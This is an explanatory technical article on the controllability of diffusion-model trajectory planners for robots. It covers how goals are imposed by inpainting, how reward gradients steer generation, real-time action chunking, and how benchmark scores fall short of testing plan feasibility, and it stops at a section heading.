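# Controllability of diffusion-generated trajectories: how goals and rewards steer behaviour, and where steering fails

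## What is a diffusion-generated trajectory, and what counts as controlling it?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new data by starting with pure noise and removing the noise a little at a time. The method became known through *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which used it to produce small images of better quality than most earlier generators could. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied it to motion in a system called Diffuser. Diffuser outputs a trajectory, also called a plan. This is a sequence of future states, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, together with the actions that go with them, such as motor commands.

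By default, a diffusion model trained on trajectories produces motion that resembles its training data. People usually want a more specific behaviour, such as a robot arm putting the kettle on one particular burner. Controllability is the extent to which they can get it. They may fix part of the trajectory in advance, steer generation towards higher reward, give the model the desired outcome as an input, or generate many plans and pick one.

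### From recorded motion to noise and back

Training starts from recordings. Janner and colleagues write each recorded trajectory, $\tau$, as an array with one column per time step. The column for time step $t$ holds the state at that moment, $s_t$, and below it the action taken in that state, $a_t$. For a ball rolling through a maze, the state is the ball's position and velocity, and the action is a push in some direction. The network processes the actions simply as extra rows of numbers.

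The training procedure then spoils the recording with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. A fixed schedule of small numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_N$ sets how much noise comes in at each level. With $\alpha_i = 1 - \beta_i$, and $\bar\alpha_i$ for the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to level $i$, the noisy trajectory at level $i$ is

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

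This formula reaches any noise level in one step, which keeps the computation needed for training low. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels in their image experiments, with $\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. At the last level, the weight on the original, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}$, is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the recording remains.

The network, $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy array and the level $i$, and has to work out which noise went in. Its training loss is

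$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,\epsilon,\,\tau^0}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Each training step mixes a random recording with a random draw of noise at a random noise level, then penalises the squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction. This loss has no reward term, so the network learns from clumsy recordings exactly as it learns from skilled ones.

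Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the best possible guess for a network trained with a squared loss is an average over every noise pattern that could have produced the noisy array. At high noise levels, many different trajectories fit the same array, so removing all the predicted noise at once would return a blurred average of those trajectories. For example, if half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs straight through it.

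Generation therefore proceeds in small denoising steps. It starts from an array of pure noise, $\tau^N$, and repeats

$$\tau^{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(\tau^i - \frac{1-\alpha_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\right) + \sigma_i z$$

until $i$ reaches zero. The bracket takes away a portion of the predicted noise. The last term puts a little fresh noise $z$ back in, with a preset size $\sigma_i$, except at the final step. Early steps settle the overall structure, and later steps fill in detail. Because both the starting array and the fresh noise are random, the same model gives a different trajectory on each run, and one run may go left where another goes right.

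The predicted noise also has a second meaning, on which much of steering rests. For a perfectly trained network,

$$\nabla \log p_i(\tau^i) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}.$$

The left-hand side is the score, the gradient of the log probability density at noise level $i$. It gives the direction in which to change a noisy trajectory to make it more probable. Gradients can be summed, so an engineer can add to the score a gradient that points towards high reward.

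### Two kinds of step

The index $i$ counts denoising steps, or rounds of noise removal, while $t$ counts time steps in the world. In Janner and colleagues' walking and running experiments, 20 denoising steps produced a plan of 32 time steps; in block stacking, 100 denoising steps produced a plan of 128. Each denoising step revises the entire array, so the beginning and end of the plan take shape together.

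Most predictive models of motion run forwards, from one state to the next. That order does not suit planning towards a goal well, because the right next move depends on where the trajectory has to end. Diffuser instead denoises the whole plan together. Its network slides a filter along the time axis, relating each moment only to its neighbours within one denoising step. Over many steps, this local consistency spreads across the whole plan. As a side effect, the model can join pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight-line trajectories, Diffuser produced V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they crossed.

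A diffusion planner does not need the filter. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models and got better results from a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, than from a U-Net, the type of network Diffuser uses.

### Planners and policies

Diffuser is a diffusion planner, which generates a long trajectory of states and actions. A diffusion policy generates only the next action or a short run of actions, given what the robot currently observes. In the best-known example, *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained robot arms on human demonstrations. Their policy models the distribution of actions given observations, $p(A_t \mid O_t)$, whereas Diffuser models the two jointly.

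Leaving out future states saves time. Chi and colleagues' policy, trained with 100 denoising steps but run with only 10, produced its output in 0.1 seconds on a single graphics card. But leaving them out also limits control, because a condition such as "be at the door by time step 50" concerns a future state, and the policy's output contains none. Chi and colleagues dropped Diffuser's method of writing the goal into the array, so in their system a goal has to enter as an input to the network. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, a 2025 paper on legged robots, by contrast describes a system that generates states along with actions, so that the robot can plan for new behaviour after training.

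Planners and policies mostly run in the same loop, called receding-horizon control. The system generates a stretch of motion, executes the beginning of it, observes the world again and generates a new stretch to replace the rest, so much of each plan is never executed. The reward-seeking form of Diffuser executes one action before replanning. Chi and colleagues' policy predicts a longer run of actions and executes a fixed number of them, because a robot that chose again at every step might keep switching between passing an object on the left and on the right. The loop remains standard at short horizons, according to *Non-Prehensile Multi-Object Placement with Mobile Robots via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Planning* (2026), which concerns robots that push objects without gripping them.

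Repeated generation is slow, which has drawn researchers to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) reports that diffusion-based control usually takes 5 to 100 network evaluations per action. Flow matching also turns noise into data, but its network learns a velocity that moves each sample along a nearly straight path without adding fresh noise, so it needs fewer steps.

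### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Much of the evidence about steering comes from offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning, usually by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The total reward along a trajectory is its return. An offline learner runs no new trials and has only a fixed set of recordings, perhaps of mediocre behaviour. It must do better than the recorded behaviour while avoiding situations the recordings don't cover.

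Nahim and colleagues give the usual way of writing down that compromise: maximise expected return, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. The problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the recorded behaviour, $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how much return counts against familiarity. The symbol $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". An action becomes likely when it is both familiar and good.

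### Steering as a product of two functions

Janner and colleagues give whole trajectories the same treatment. To steer, they sample from

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau).$$

The function $p$ is the trained diffusion model, which represents which trajectories are plausible, and $h$ specifies which ones are wanted. Because the two are separate, one trained model can serve several tasks. For example, a single Diffuser handled three different block-stacking problems, with only $h$ changing between them.

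The main steering methods differ in their choice of $h$ and how they apply it. To reach a goal, $h$ can be zero for every trajectory that misses it, which amounts to fixing the goal in the array and letting the model fill in the rest (inpainting). To obtain reward, $h$ can be the exponential of the return, whose gradient then adjusts every denoising step (classifier guidance). The network can also take the desired outcome $y$ as an input and learn $p(\tau \mid y)$ directly, which by Bayes' rule means $h(\tau) = p(y \mid \tau)$. Classifier-free guidance builds on this and amplifies the effect of the input.

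Suppose 90 per cent of recorded trajectories take the left corridor and 10 per cent the right, and the right-hand route earns 3 more units of return. If $h$ is the exponential of the return, it multiplies the weight of the right-hand route by $e^3$, about 20, relative to the left. The right-hand share of the steered samples rises from 10 per cent to about 69. The other 31 per cent still take the worse corridor, because sampling from the product makes high-return trajectories more likely but doesn't always pick the best one.

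A "plausible" motion here is one that was common in the recordings, which is what the model's $p$ reflects, not one that physics allows. The model can therefore give a low $p$ to a possible manoeuvre that nobody recorded and a high $p$ to a bad habit that everybody recorded. The methods also sample from the product only approximately. Janner and colleagues note that exact sampling is intractable in the reward case, and they use a Gaussian approximation at each denoising step.

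### Four tests of control

*GenCtrl* (2026) applies control engineering's formal definition of controllability to generative models. The reachable set is everything that some sequence of inputs can make the model produce from a given starting state. The model is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting state. By this definition, the language and image models tested were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks.

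For motion, reachability of this kind is only a beginning. The output is a plan, and somebody's robot still has to carry it out. Control of a generated trajectory can succeed or fail on four separate tests:

1. The plan meets the condition. If the request was to end at the door, the last state in the array is at the door. This is a check on paper, and inpainting passes it for the fixed entries by construction.
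2. The plan is feasible, meaning that the real system could follow it. Diffuser generates states and actions side by side, and no simulator checks that each action really leads from one state to the next. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) argues that diffusion planners cannot guarantee feasible plans, because sampling is random.
3. The executed motion follows the plan. Wheels slip, and small errors add up. In their maze experiments Janner and colleagues ran each plan open loop, that is, without generating a new one along the way, so an error in the plan had no later plan to correct it.
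4. The outcome is what the person wanted, and not merely what the reward measured. Part of the motive for Diffuser was that powerful optimisers exploit the errors in a learned model of the world, and return plans that score well and make little sense. A learned predictor of reward has errors of its own to exploit.

A plan that ends at the door but crosses a wall on the way reaches the goal on paper but fails when executed. The opposite can also happen. In a receding-horizon loop, a plan can be nonsense from its tenth time step onwards and do no harm if its first steps are sound and a better plan replaces it before the bad steps are executed, so good behaviour is only weak evidence that the plans are good.

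### The benchmark tasks and their scores

Researchers mostly compare methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded data and simulated tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built for offline reinforcement learning. It features prominently in Ubukata, Li and Tei's (2024) *Diffusion Model for Planning*, a review of 41 papers, and the dataset library *Minari* (2026) still hosts 31 D4RL datasets. Four groups of tasks recur:

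- In Maze2D, a ball must reach a fixed goal in a maze, after training on recordings of journeys between random points.
- AntMaze replaces the ball with a simulated four-legged robot that has eight joints, and pays a reward only on arrival.
- In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm must bring several household objects into a requested arrangement, for example microwave open and kettle on the top burner.
- The MuJoCo locomotion tasks, named after the physics simulator they run in, require simulated bodies called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d to move forward, with recordings of mixed quality to learn from.

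Results usually appear as a normalised score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A score of 0 is the average return of random actions and 100 is that of an expert, but what counts as an expert varies by task. In Maze2D it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data, which Diffuser beat with a score of 123 in the largest maze. In the locomotion tasks it is an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. For AntMaze and Franka Kitchen, Fu and colleagues used an estimate of the highest possible score, so 100 is roughly the maximum.

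All of these scores measure the reward collected by the executed motion, not whether any single plan was feasible or whether the robot followed it. In AntMaze, a robot earns the same reward for reaching the goal whether it walks there smoothly or lurches against the walls on the way.

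## How are the current state and the goal imposed on a plan?

Every plan has to start from the robot's current state, and many also have to reach a particular goal state. Diffuser writes these states into the trajectory and keeps them fixed, while diffusion policies take them as extra inputs to the network. Some systems do both.

### Overwriting part of the trajectory

The term inpainting comes from image editing, where a model fills in a missing part of a photograph to match the surrounding pixels. Janner and colleagues treat a plan the same way. After every denoising step, the sampler replaces the model's output at the known positions with the required values. To plan a ball's path across a maze, it overwrites the first and last states, and the model fills in the rest. When Diffuser is guided by reward, the sampler also overwrites the first state, because even a high-return plan is useless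 unless it starts from the robot's current state.

The last overwrite comes after the last denoising step, so the finished plan contains exactly the requested values, however bad the model is. The overwrite guarantees only those values, so the state just before the goal may still be much farther from it than the agent can move in one time step.

The rest of the plan should look like a random draw from all the plausible trajectories that pass through the fixed points. Overwriting does not ensure this, even with a perfect network, and a very small example shows why.

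### A walk of three points

Take random walks that start at 0 and make two steps, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the request is for a walk that ends at 2. The probability of a middle point $x$ is then proportional to the probability of stepping from 0 to $x$, times the probability of stepping from $x$ to 2:

$$p(x \mid \text{end at } 2) \;\propto\; e^{-x^2/2}\; e^{-(2-x)^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-1)^2}.$$

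This is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2. The middle point should be halfway on average, and it should vary less than in a free walk because the end is now fixed as well as the start.

Now give a diffusion model perfect training on unrestricted walks and impose the endpoint by overwriting. Write $y_1$ for the noisy middle point and $y_2$ for the noisy endpoint, with $\bar\alpha$ again running from near 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean trajectory. The model's score for the middle point is

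$$\frac{\bar\alpha\, y_2 - (1+\bar\alpha)\,y_1}{1+\bar\alpha-\bar\alpha^2}, \qquad\text{but for walks that end at 2 it should be}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha} - y_1}{1-\bar\alpha/2}.$$

Overwriting sets $y_2 = 2$ at every noise level. Early in generation, at $\bar\alpha = 0.01$ and with the middle point at 0, the model pushes the middle point upwards with a force of 0.02, a fifth of the correct push of 0.10. The network learned from endpoints that were almost pure noise at this level, so it treats an endpoint value of 2 as almost no evidence of where the walk ends. The formulas for the two pushes agree once the noise is gone, but by then too few steps are left for the weak early pushes to be corrected. With very many small denoising steps, overwriting gives the middle point a mean of about 0.90 and a variance of about 0.58.

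This mild error hardly matters in a walk this short, but it could matter more in a maze. The early denoising steps determine which corridor a plan takes, so if the goal has little effect on those steps, the plan may follow the wrong one and end with a jump to the goal.

### Resampling and particles

In a master's thesis on path planning, Zahradnik (2024) compares Diffuser's overwriting with RePaint, a method for images. RePaint adds noise to the known part before writing it in, so the network receives the kind of input it was trained on. A known value $c$ enters as $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,c + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z$, where $z$ is fresh noise.

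By itself this makes the three-point walk worse. The mean of the middle point falls to about 0.70 because the goal is now an even fainter signal in the early steps. Repeating the denoising steps, usually called resampling, fixes this. After a denoising step, the sampler adds one step's worth of noise back and denoises again, several times over, so that the free entries can adjust to the fixed ones. In the three-point case, enough repeats at the last, nearly noise-free levels bring the mean to 1 and the variance to 1/2. But every repeat requires another run of the network, and a robot that replans many times a minute has little time for extra runs.

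Particle methods use the extra computation to generate many copies of the trajectory in parallel. They first add noise to the known endpoint in steps until it is pure noise, recording its value at each noise level. At each denoising step, they score every copy by the probability the model assigns to the endpoint's next recorded value given that copy, then duplicate the high scorers and drop the low ones. If a copy's middle point has drifted to −1, the model predicts an endpoint well short of 2, so that copy is likely to be dropped. With a perfect model, the survivors approach the correct distribution as the number of copies grows. With only a handful of copies, the survivors may all descend from one early copy that scored well by chance, which leaves little variety among them.

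Zahradnik reported that plain overwriting worked well for a point robot moving in two dimensions, so the flaw in the theory does not have to ruin the plans. Training the network with clean endpoints can also avoid the flaw altogether.

### Were the start and goal part of the training?

If the network is trained with clean endpoints throughout, it learns how the middle of a trajectory depends on a known endpoint, much as it would learn to use an input. In the three-point example, a perfectly trained network of this kind has the correct score at every noise level, so the same overwriting procedure gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/2.

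The training loss that Janner and colleagues print adds noise to the whole recording, with no step that restores the clean values at the conditioned positions. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.model.template.diffusion*, an independent version of Diffuser in an open-source library, includes that step before passing the array to the network. It also overwrites the network's output at those positions, so the network learns nothing from the loss there. According to DI-engine's documentation, the function that does the overwriting replaces the state at a given time step and leaves the action beside it free.

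In this version, the model learns during training to use any state that the training data supplies as a condition. It is unclear from the file whether those states included the maze goal in the original experiments. Janner and colleagues keep the maze experiments in a separate branch of their GitHub repository, and Zahradnik judged the released code too incomplete to rebuild a full training set-up. Diffuser's maze results are therefore weak evidence that a model can plan around a fixed state without being trained to do so, because the model may have been trained with goals as conditions.

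*EDMP* (2023), a later planner for robot arms, explicitly holds the first and last states at their true values at every noise level during training. *Accelerated Multi-Modal Motion Planning Using Context-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025) also keeps the start and goal free of noise during training and fixes them again during generation, but it takes information about the surroundings as an input.

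If the network has seen clean values only at the two ends of a trajectory, adding a waypoint later, such as a doorway to pass through at time step 60, brings back the full mismatch from the three-point walk. *ChronoForest* (2026) avoids this without new training. At each denoising step, its network estimates the noise-free trajectory, the planner corrects that estimate around the boundaries between segments of the plan, and the sampler continues from the corrected estimate. The requirement and the estimate are both clean, so the network never has to process a clean value as if it were noisy.

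### Diffuser in the mazes

Janner and colleagues tested inpainting on Maze2D, where the goal is always in the same place, and on their variant Multi2D, which draws a new goal for every episode. For Multi2D, they changed the goal written into the plan without retraining Diffuser. They mainly compared Diffuser with IQL (implicit Q-learning), an offline reinforcement learning method that learns how valuable each action is and generates no plans. For Multi2D, they gave IQL the goal as an input and trained it on goals taken from later points in the same recordings. The table gives normalised scores.

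| Maze | Plan length (time steps) | Diffuser, fixed goal | IQL, fixed goal | Diffuser, random goals | IQL, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 128 | 113.9 | 47.4 | 128.9 | 24.8 |
| Medium | 265 | 121.5 | 34.9 | 127.2 | 12.1 |
| Large | 384 | 123.0 | 58.6 | 132.1 | 13.9 |
| Average | | 119.5 | 47.0 | 129.4 | 16.9 |

IQL's average score fell by almost two thirds when the goals were random instead of fixed, while Diffuser's did not fall. A comparison with MPPI, a classical planner that tries random variations on a sequence of actions, helps to explain why Diffuser does so well here. MPPI had access to the simulator's true physics but still averaged only 16.2 with the fixed goal and 21.5 with random ones. Knowing exactly how each push moves the ball is of little use if the planner never finds a route hundreds of steps long. Diffuser was trained on recordings from these same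 mazes, which gave it plenty of material for building routes. Goals and mazes unlike the recordings are a harder case.

Like the other benchmark scores, these measure only the reward collected, not whether the plans are sound. They are also averages, so 129.4 is not a success rate and doesn't show how often the ball failed to reach the goal. The scores also can't settle the question from the three-point walk. If two corridors lead to the goal and the recordings use both equally, a sampler that always picks the left one can score as well as one that splits its plans evenly between them.

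### States and images as inputs

Diffusion policies feed observations into the network as a separate input, because a camera image does not fit into a trajectory of joint angles. In Columbia University's published settings for one version of Diffusion Policy, the network denoises an array of 16 actions with 10 numbers each, using another 106 numbers that describe the two latest observations. The robot executes 8 actions, and then the policy generates a new array. Only the actions contain noise, both in training and in use, so the network learns the distribution of actions given observations directly and avoids the mismatch that overwriting can cause.

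*Keypoint-based Diffusion for Robotic Motion Planning on the NICOL Robot* (Clasmeier, Habekost and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design for whole motion plans. The arm's start and goal positions are joined into one list of numbers with a summary of the obstacles, which is computed from a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the objects' surfaces). A small component uses this list to compute how much to scale and shift each of the network's internal signals, a technique known as FiLM. The network then produces 16 positions on the way to the goal.

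An input of this kind influences the plan without fixing any part of it. In Clasmeier and colleagues' system, the plan's last position may miss the goal, and the planner then starts again from that position. Overwriting would always put the goal in the plan, but possibly with an impossible jump just before it.

The network can also ignore an input. Some of the generated plans went straight through the obstacles, so Clasmeier and colleagues retrained the model without the point cloud, its only information about the obstacles. On their refined training data, the retrained model solved 92.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 91.2 per cent for the model with the point cloud. It could do this well because a problem counted as solved if at least one plan in a batch reached the goal without a collision, and a separate check identified the plans that collided. Clasmeier and colleagues also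 attribute the result to the narrow task, which used a tabletop set-up and a fixed hand orientation. The model had learned a handful of typical arm movements, and one of them usually avoided the boxes.

*Conditioning Matters* (2025) describes loss collapse, a general mechanism behind such failures. If the network has trouble telling conditions apart, the training objective degenerates into learning the distribution of actions regardless of condition. To counter this, the paper proposes making the random starting point of generation depend on the condition too. *DiPLO* (2026), a planner for mobile robots that handle objects, also makes its initial noise depend on the condition, and feeds the condition to the network at every denoising step.

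Even when the network uses an input, it may give it too much or too little weight. *Factorizing Diffusion Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (2025) points out that sweeping depends mostly on the robot's joint readings and finding an object depends mostly on vision, but standard diffusion policies condition on all inputs jointly for every task.

A robot may be told to find an object it can't yet see, so it doesn't know where the goal is. *Planning as In-Painting* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has the model generate a guess at the goal together with the route, using the instruction as an input. The array is a stack of maps. Some layers hold what the robot has observed and stay fixed, others hold its future positions, and one holds the estimated goal. After each step, the robot observes more of its surroundings and the model regenerates both the route and the goal estimate.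 Control is looser here than in Diffuser's mazes, because the plan leads to wherever the model estimates the goal to be.

### Joining one run of actions to the next

A robot that replans must also impose its current motion on each new plan. To save time, Janner and colleagues reused the previous plan, adding a little noise to it and denoising it again. On one walking task, this let them cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with only a small loss in performance.

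For large robot models, the difficulty is delay. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. This may take a tenth of a second or more, during which a robot running at 50 actions per second executes five or more actions. If the robot stops to wait for each new chunk, its motion is halting. If it keeps moving and switches when the new chunk arrives, the two chunks may conflict. For example, the old chunk may steer the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it, so the arm jerks at the switch. Averaging the two chunks would steer the arm into the obstacle.

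Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, treat generating a new action chunk as an inpainting problem. Their method, real-time chunking, needs no retraining. While the model computes the new chunk, the robot is certain to execute the next few actions of the old one, so the sampler freezes those actions at the start of the new chunk and fills in the rest to follow on from them.

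Their sampler doesn't overwrite anything. At each denoising step it estimates the finished chunk $\hat A$, compares it with the old chunk $Y$, and adds a correction to the network's output $v$:

$$v + k\,(Y - \hat A)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A}.$$

Here $A$ is the current noisy chunk, $k$ is the correction strength, which is capped because generation became unstable without a limit, and $W$ holds a weight for each action. Because the derivative is taken through the network, the correction changes the free actions as well as the frozen ones. However, the new chunk matches the frozen actions only approximately. The robot executes the old chunk's version of those actions anyway, but a poor match can still cause a jump when it switches to the new chunk.

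Black and colleagues therefore gave some weight to every action where the two chunks overlap, not only the frozen ones. In a chunk of 16 actions with a delay of 4, the four frozen actions get a weight of 1. The weight falls from about 0.7 to 0.01 over the next seven, so the model can still revise those actions in response to new observations. The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk and get a weight of 0.

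On 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, Black and colleagues found that the method handled delay better than the alternatives, which included averaging and choosing the best match among many samples. They then ran 480 trials on real two-armed robots, with tasks such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay did not slow the method's progress. Robots that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay grew, and averaging shook the arms so badly that it triggered the safety stop.

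Tracing the mismatch back through the network takes time, which adds to the delay the method is meant to handle. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moves this work into training. It trains the network on recorded chunks whose first few actions are clean, varies the number of clean actions at random, and computes the loss only on the others. The network learns to condition on the frozen actions in the same way that motion-planning networks learn to condition on clean endpoints.

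In simulation, this did better than the original method once the delay reached two time steps, and the gap widened with longer delays. At delays of zero and one, it did very slightly worse. On real robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two methods were about equally fast and successful, and the total delay fell from 135 to 108 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also adapts the model during training, adds no computation while the robot runs, and reports better results than existing strategies.

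The training-time version trades away some flexibility. It can hold the first few actions fixed but cannot give partial weight to the ones after them, and engineers have to guess the length of the delays in advance. The original method can change the weights and delay as needed, because it imposes them on a model that was not trained for them.

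## How does the gradient of a reward steer generation?

Inpainting needs a target state, which many tasks don't have. A walking robot should cover as much ground as possible without falling, but nobody can say in advance what its joint angles should be at time step 30. Engineers can usually write down a reward for each time step instead. Classifier guidance, a technique from image generation, uses the gradient of that reward to adjust the trajectory slightly at every denoising step.

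### From a reward to a push

Janner and colleagues start by treating success as a random event. Let $\mathcal{O}_t = 1$ mean that time step $t$ was optimal, and give this event the probability $\exp(r(s_t, a_t))$, where $r$ is the reward. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. Subtracting a constant from all of them achieves this and has no other effect on plans of a fixed length. The probability that every time step was optimal is then

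$$p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid \tau) = \prod_t \exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big) = \exp\big(\mathcal{J}(\tau)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{J}(\tau)$ is the return of the whole trajectory. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of trajectories for which the event occurred:

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}=1) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp\big(\mathcal{J}(\tau)\big).$$

This is the earlier product of plausibility and preference, with $h = \exp(\mathcal{J})$. Finding the best plan now means drawing samples, which diffusion models do well.

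The same rule applies to a single denoising step. Without steering, the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner trajectory $x = \tau^{i-1}$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Steering multiplies this curve by $\exp(\mathcal{J}(x))$. If $\mathcal{J}$ is smooth, it is close to a straight line near $\mu$, with slope $g = \nabla \mathcal{J}(\mu)$. Completing the square then gives

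$$e^{-\frac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}\; e^{(x-\mu)^\top g} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12 (x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)}.$$

The result is the same bell curve with its centre moved by $\Sigma g$. With a guidance weight $w$ to set the strength, each denoising step becomes

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + w\,\Sigma\,\nabla \mathcal{J}(\mu),\; \Sigma\big).$$

For example, if a knee's angle at time step 12 of the plan has a variance of 0.04 at the current denoising step, and the return rises by 5 per unit of angle, then at $w = 1$ the gradient shifts the angle's mean by 0.2, which is one standard deviation. The variance is larger at noisier levels, so the same gradient moves the plan farther early in generation than late.

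The reward function applies to clean trajectories, but $\mu$ is still noisy until the end of denoising. Janner and colleagues therefore train a second network, $\mathcal{J}_\phi$, to predict the return of a clean recorded trajectory from a noisy copy of it. This network has the same architecture as the first half of the denoising network, plus a final layer that outputs a single number.

### Diffuser's planning loop

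The complete procedure for choosing one action is short:

1. Observe the current state $s$ and fill the plan with pure noise, $\tau^N$.
2. Run the denoising network on the noisy plan to get the mean $\mu$ of the next, cleaner plan.
3. Run the return predictor on $\mu$ and trace its output back to its input. This gives $\nabla \mathcal{J}_\phi(\mu)$, which has one number for every state and action entry in the plan.
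4. Draw the next plan from the bell curve centred on $\mu + w\,\Sigma\,\nabla \mathcal{J}_\phi(\mu)$.
5. Overwrite the first state of the plan with $s$.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until no noise is left.
7. Execute the first action, discard the rest of the plan and go back to line 1.

Janner and colleagues used 20 denoising steps for locomotion, so each action requires 20 runs of the denoising network and 20 gradients of the predictor. They set the guidance strength $w$ to 0.1 in all their tasks except one Hopper task, which needed 0.0001, so the right strength can vary a thousandfold.

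The reward enters only at line 3, so a new reward requires training a new predictor but not a new denoising network.

### What the push should be while the plan is still noisy

Many different clean plans could lie behind one noisy plan, and some would earn more than others. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how guidance has to combine them. Take the distribution of plans that steering is meant to produce, and add noise up to level $i$. Its density is

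$$\tilde p_i(\tau^i) = \int q(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\,\frac{p(\tau^0)\,e^{\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}}{Z}\,d\tau^0 = \frac{p_i(\tau^i)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\big]}{Z},$$

where $q$ describes the adding of noise and $Z$ is a constant. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the score that the sampler needs:

$$\nabla \log \tilde p_i(\tau^i) = \nabla \log p_i(\tau^i) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\big].$$

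The first term comes from the diffusion model and the second is the exact guidance. Diffuser replaces the exact guidance with the gradient of its return predictor. Because the predictor is trained with a squared loss, it learns the average return $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$, and the gradient of this average is the wrong guidance even if the predictor is perfect.

A case with two outcomes shows the size of the error. Suppose a noisy plan will end with a return of 4 with probability $p$, and with 0 otherwise. The average exponential is $1 + p(e^4 - 1)$ and the average return is $4p$. Both kinds of guidance push the plan in the direction that raises $p$, and their strengths per unit change in $p$ are

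$$\frac{d}{dp}\log\big(1+p(e^4-1)\big) = \frac{e^4-1}{1+p(e^4-1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,4p = 4.$$

| Probability of the good outcome | Exact guidance | Squared-error predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4 |

Early in generation, when the good outcome has only a 1 per cent chance, the predictor's gradient is about a ninth of the correct strength. Even that small chance should have a large effect, because a return of 4 makes a plan $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely in the steered distribution. Later, when success is nearly certain and the plan has little left to gain, the gradient is about four times the correct strength. It is correct when the probability of success is about 0.23.

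Adjusting $w$ can't fix this, because a weight of 8.7 would correct the push at $p = 0.01$ but make it 35 times too strong at $p = 0.99$.

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that the squared-error predictor never exceeds the quantity it approximates. This holds for the value, by Jensen's inequality, but the gradient can be too large or too small, as the two-outcome case shows. They also prove that the gap between the predictor's gradient and the exact one can grow with the size of the plan, and they attribute physically impossible plans mainly to inexact guidance.

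The error nearly vanishes when the possible returns are close together. If the good outcome were worth 0.1 instead of 4, the exact strength would stay between 0.095 and 0.105, and the predictor's would be 0.1. Lu and colleagues conclude more generally that squared-error guidance is a first-order approximation to exact guidance. The approximation is reasonable near the end of denoising, when the noisy plan almost determines its return, but poor in the early steps.

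Diffusion posterior sampling takes less work because it needs no noisy-trajectory predictor. The sampler estimates the clean plan from the noisy one and applies the ordinary reward function to that estimate. The method has trouble when the possible plans differ widely, because the estimate is their average and the reward function may penalise a collision that none of them contains. Lu and colleagues compared all three methods on two-dimensional toy problems and on offline reinforcement learning. Exact guidance did best and diffusion posterior sampling worst. In the toy problems, exact guidance had its largest advantage when the reward was weighted heavily relative to plausibility.

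### Learning the exact push

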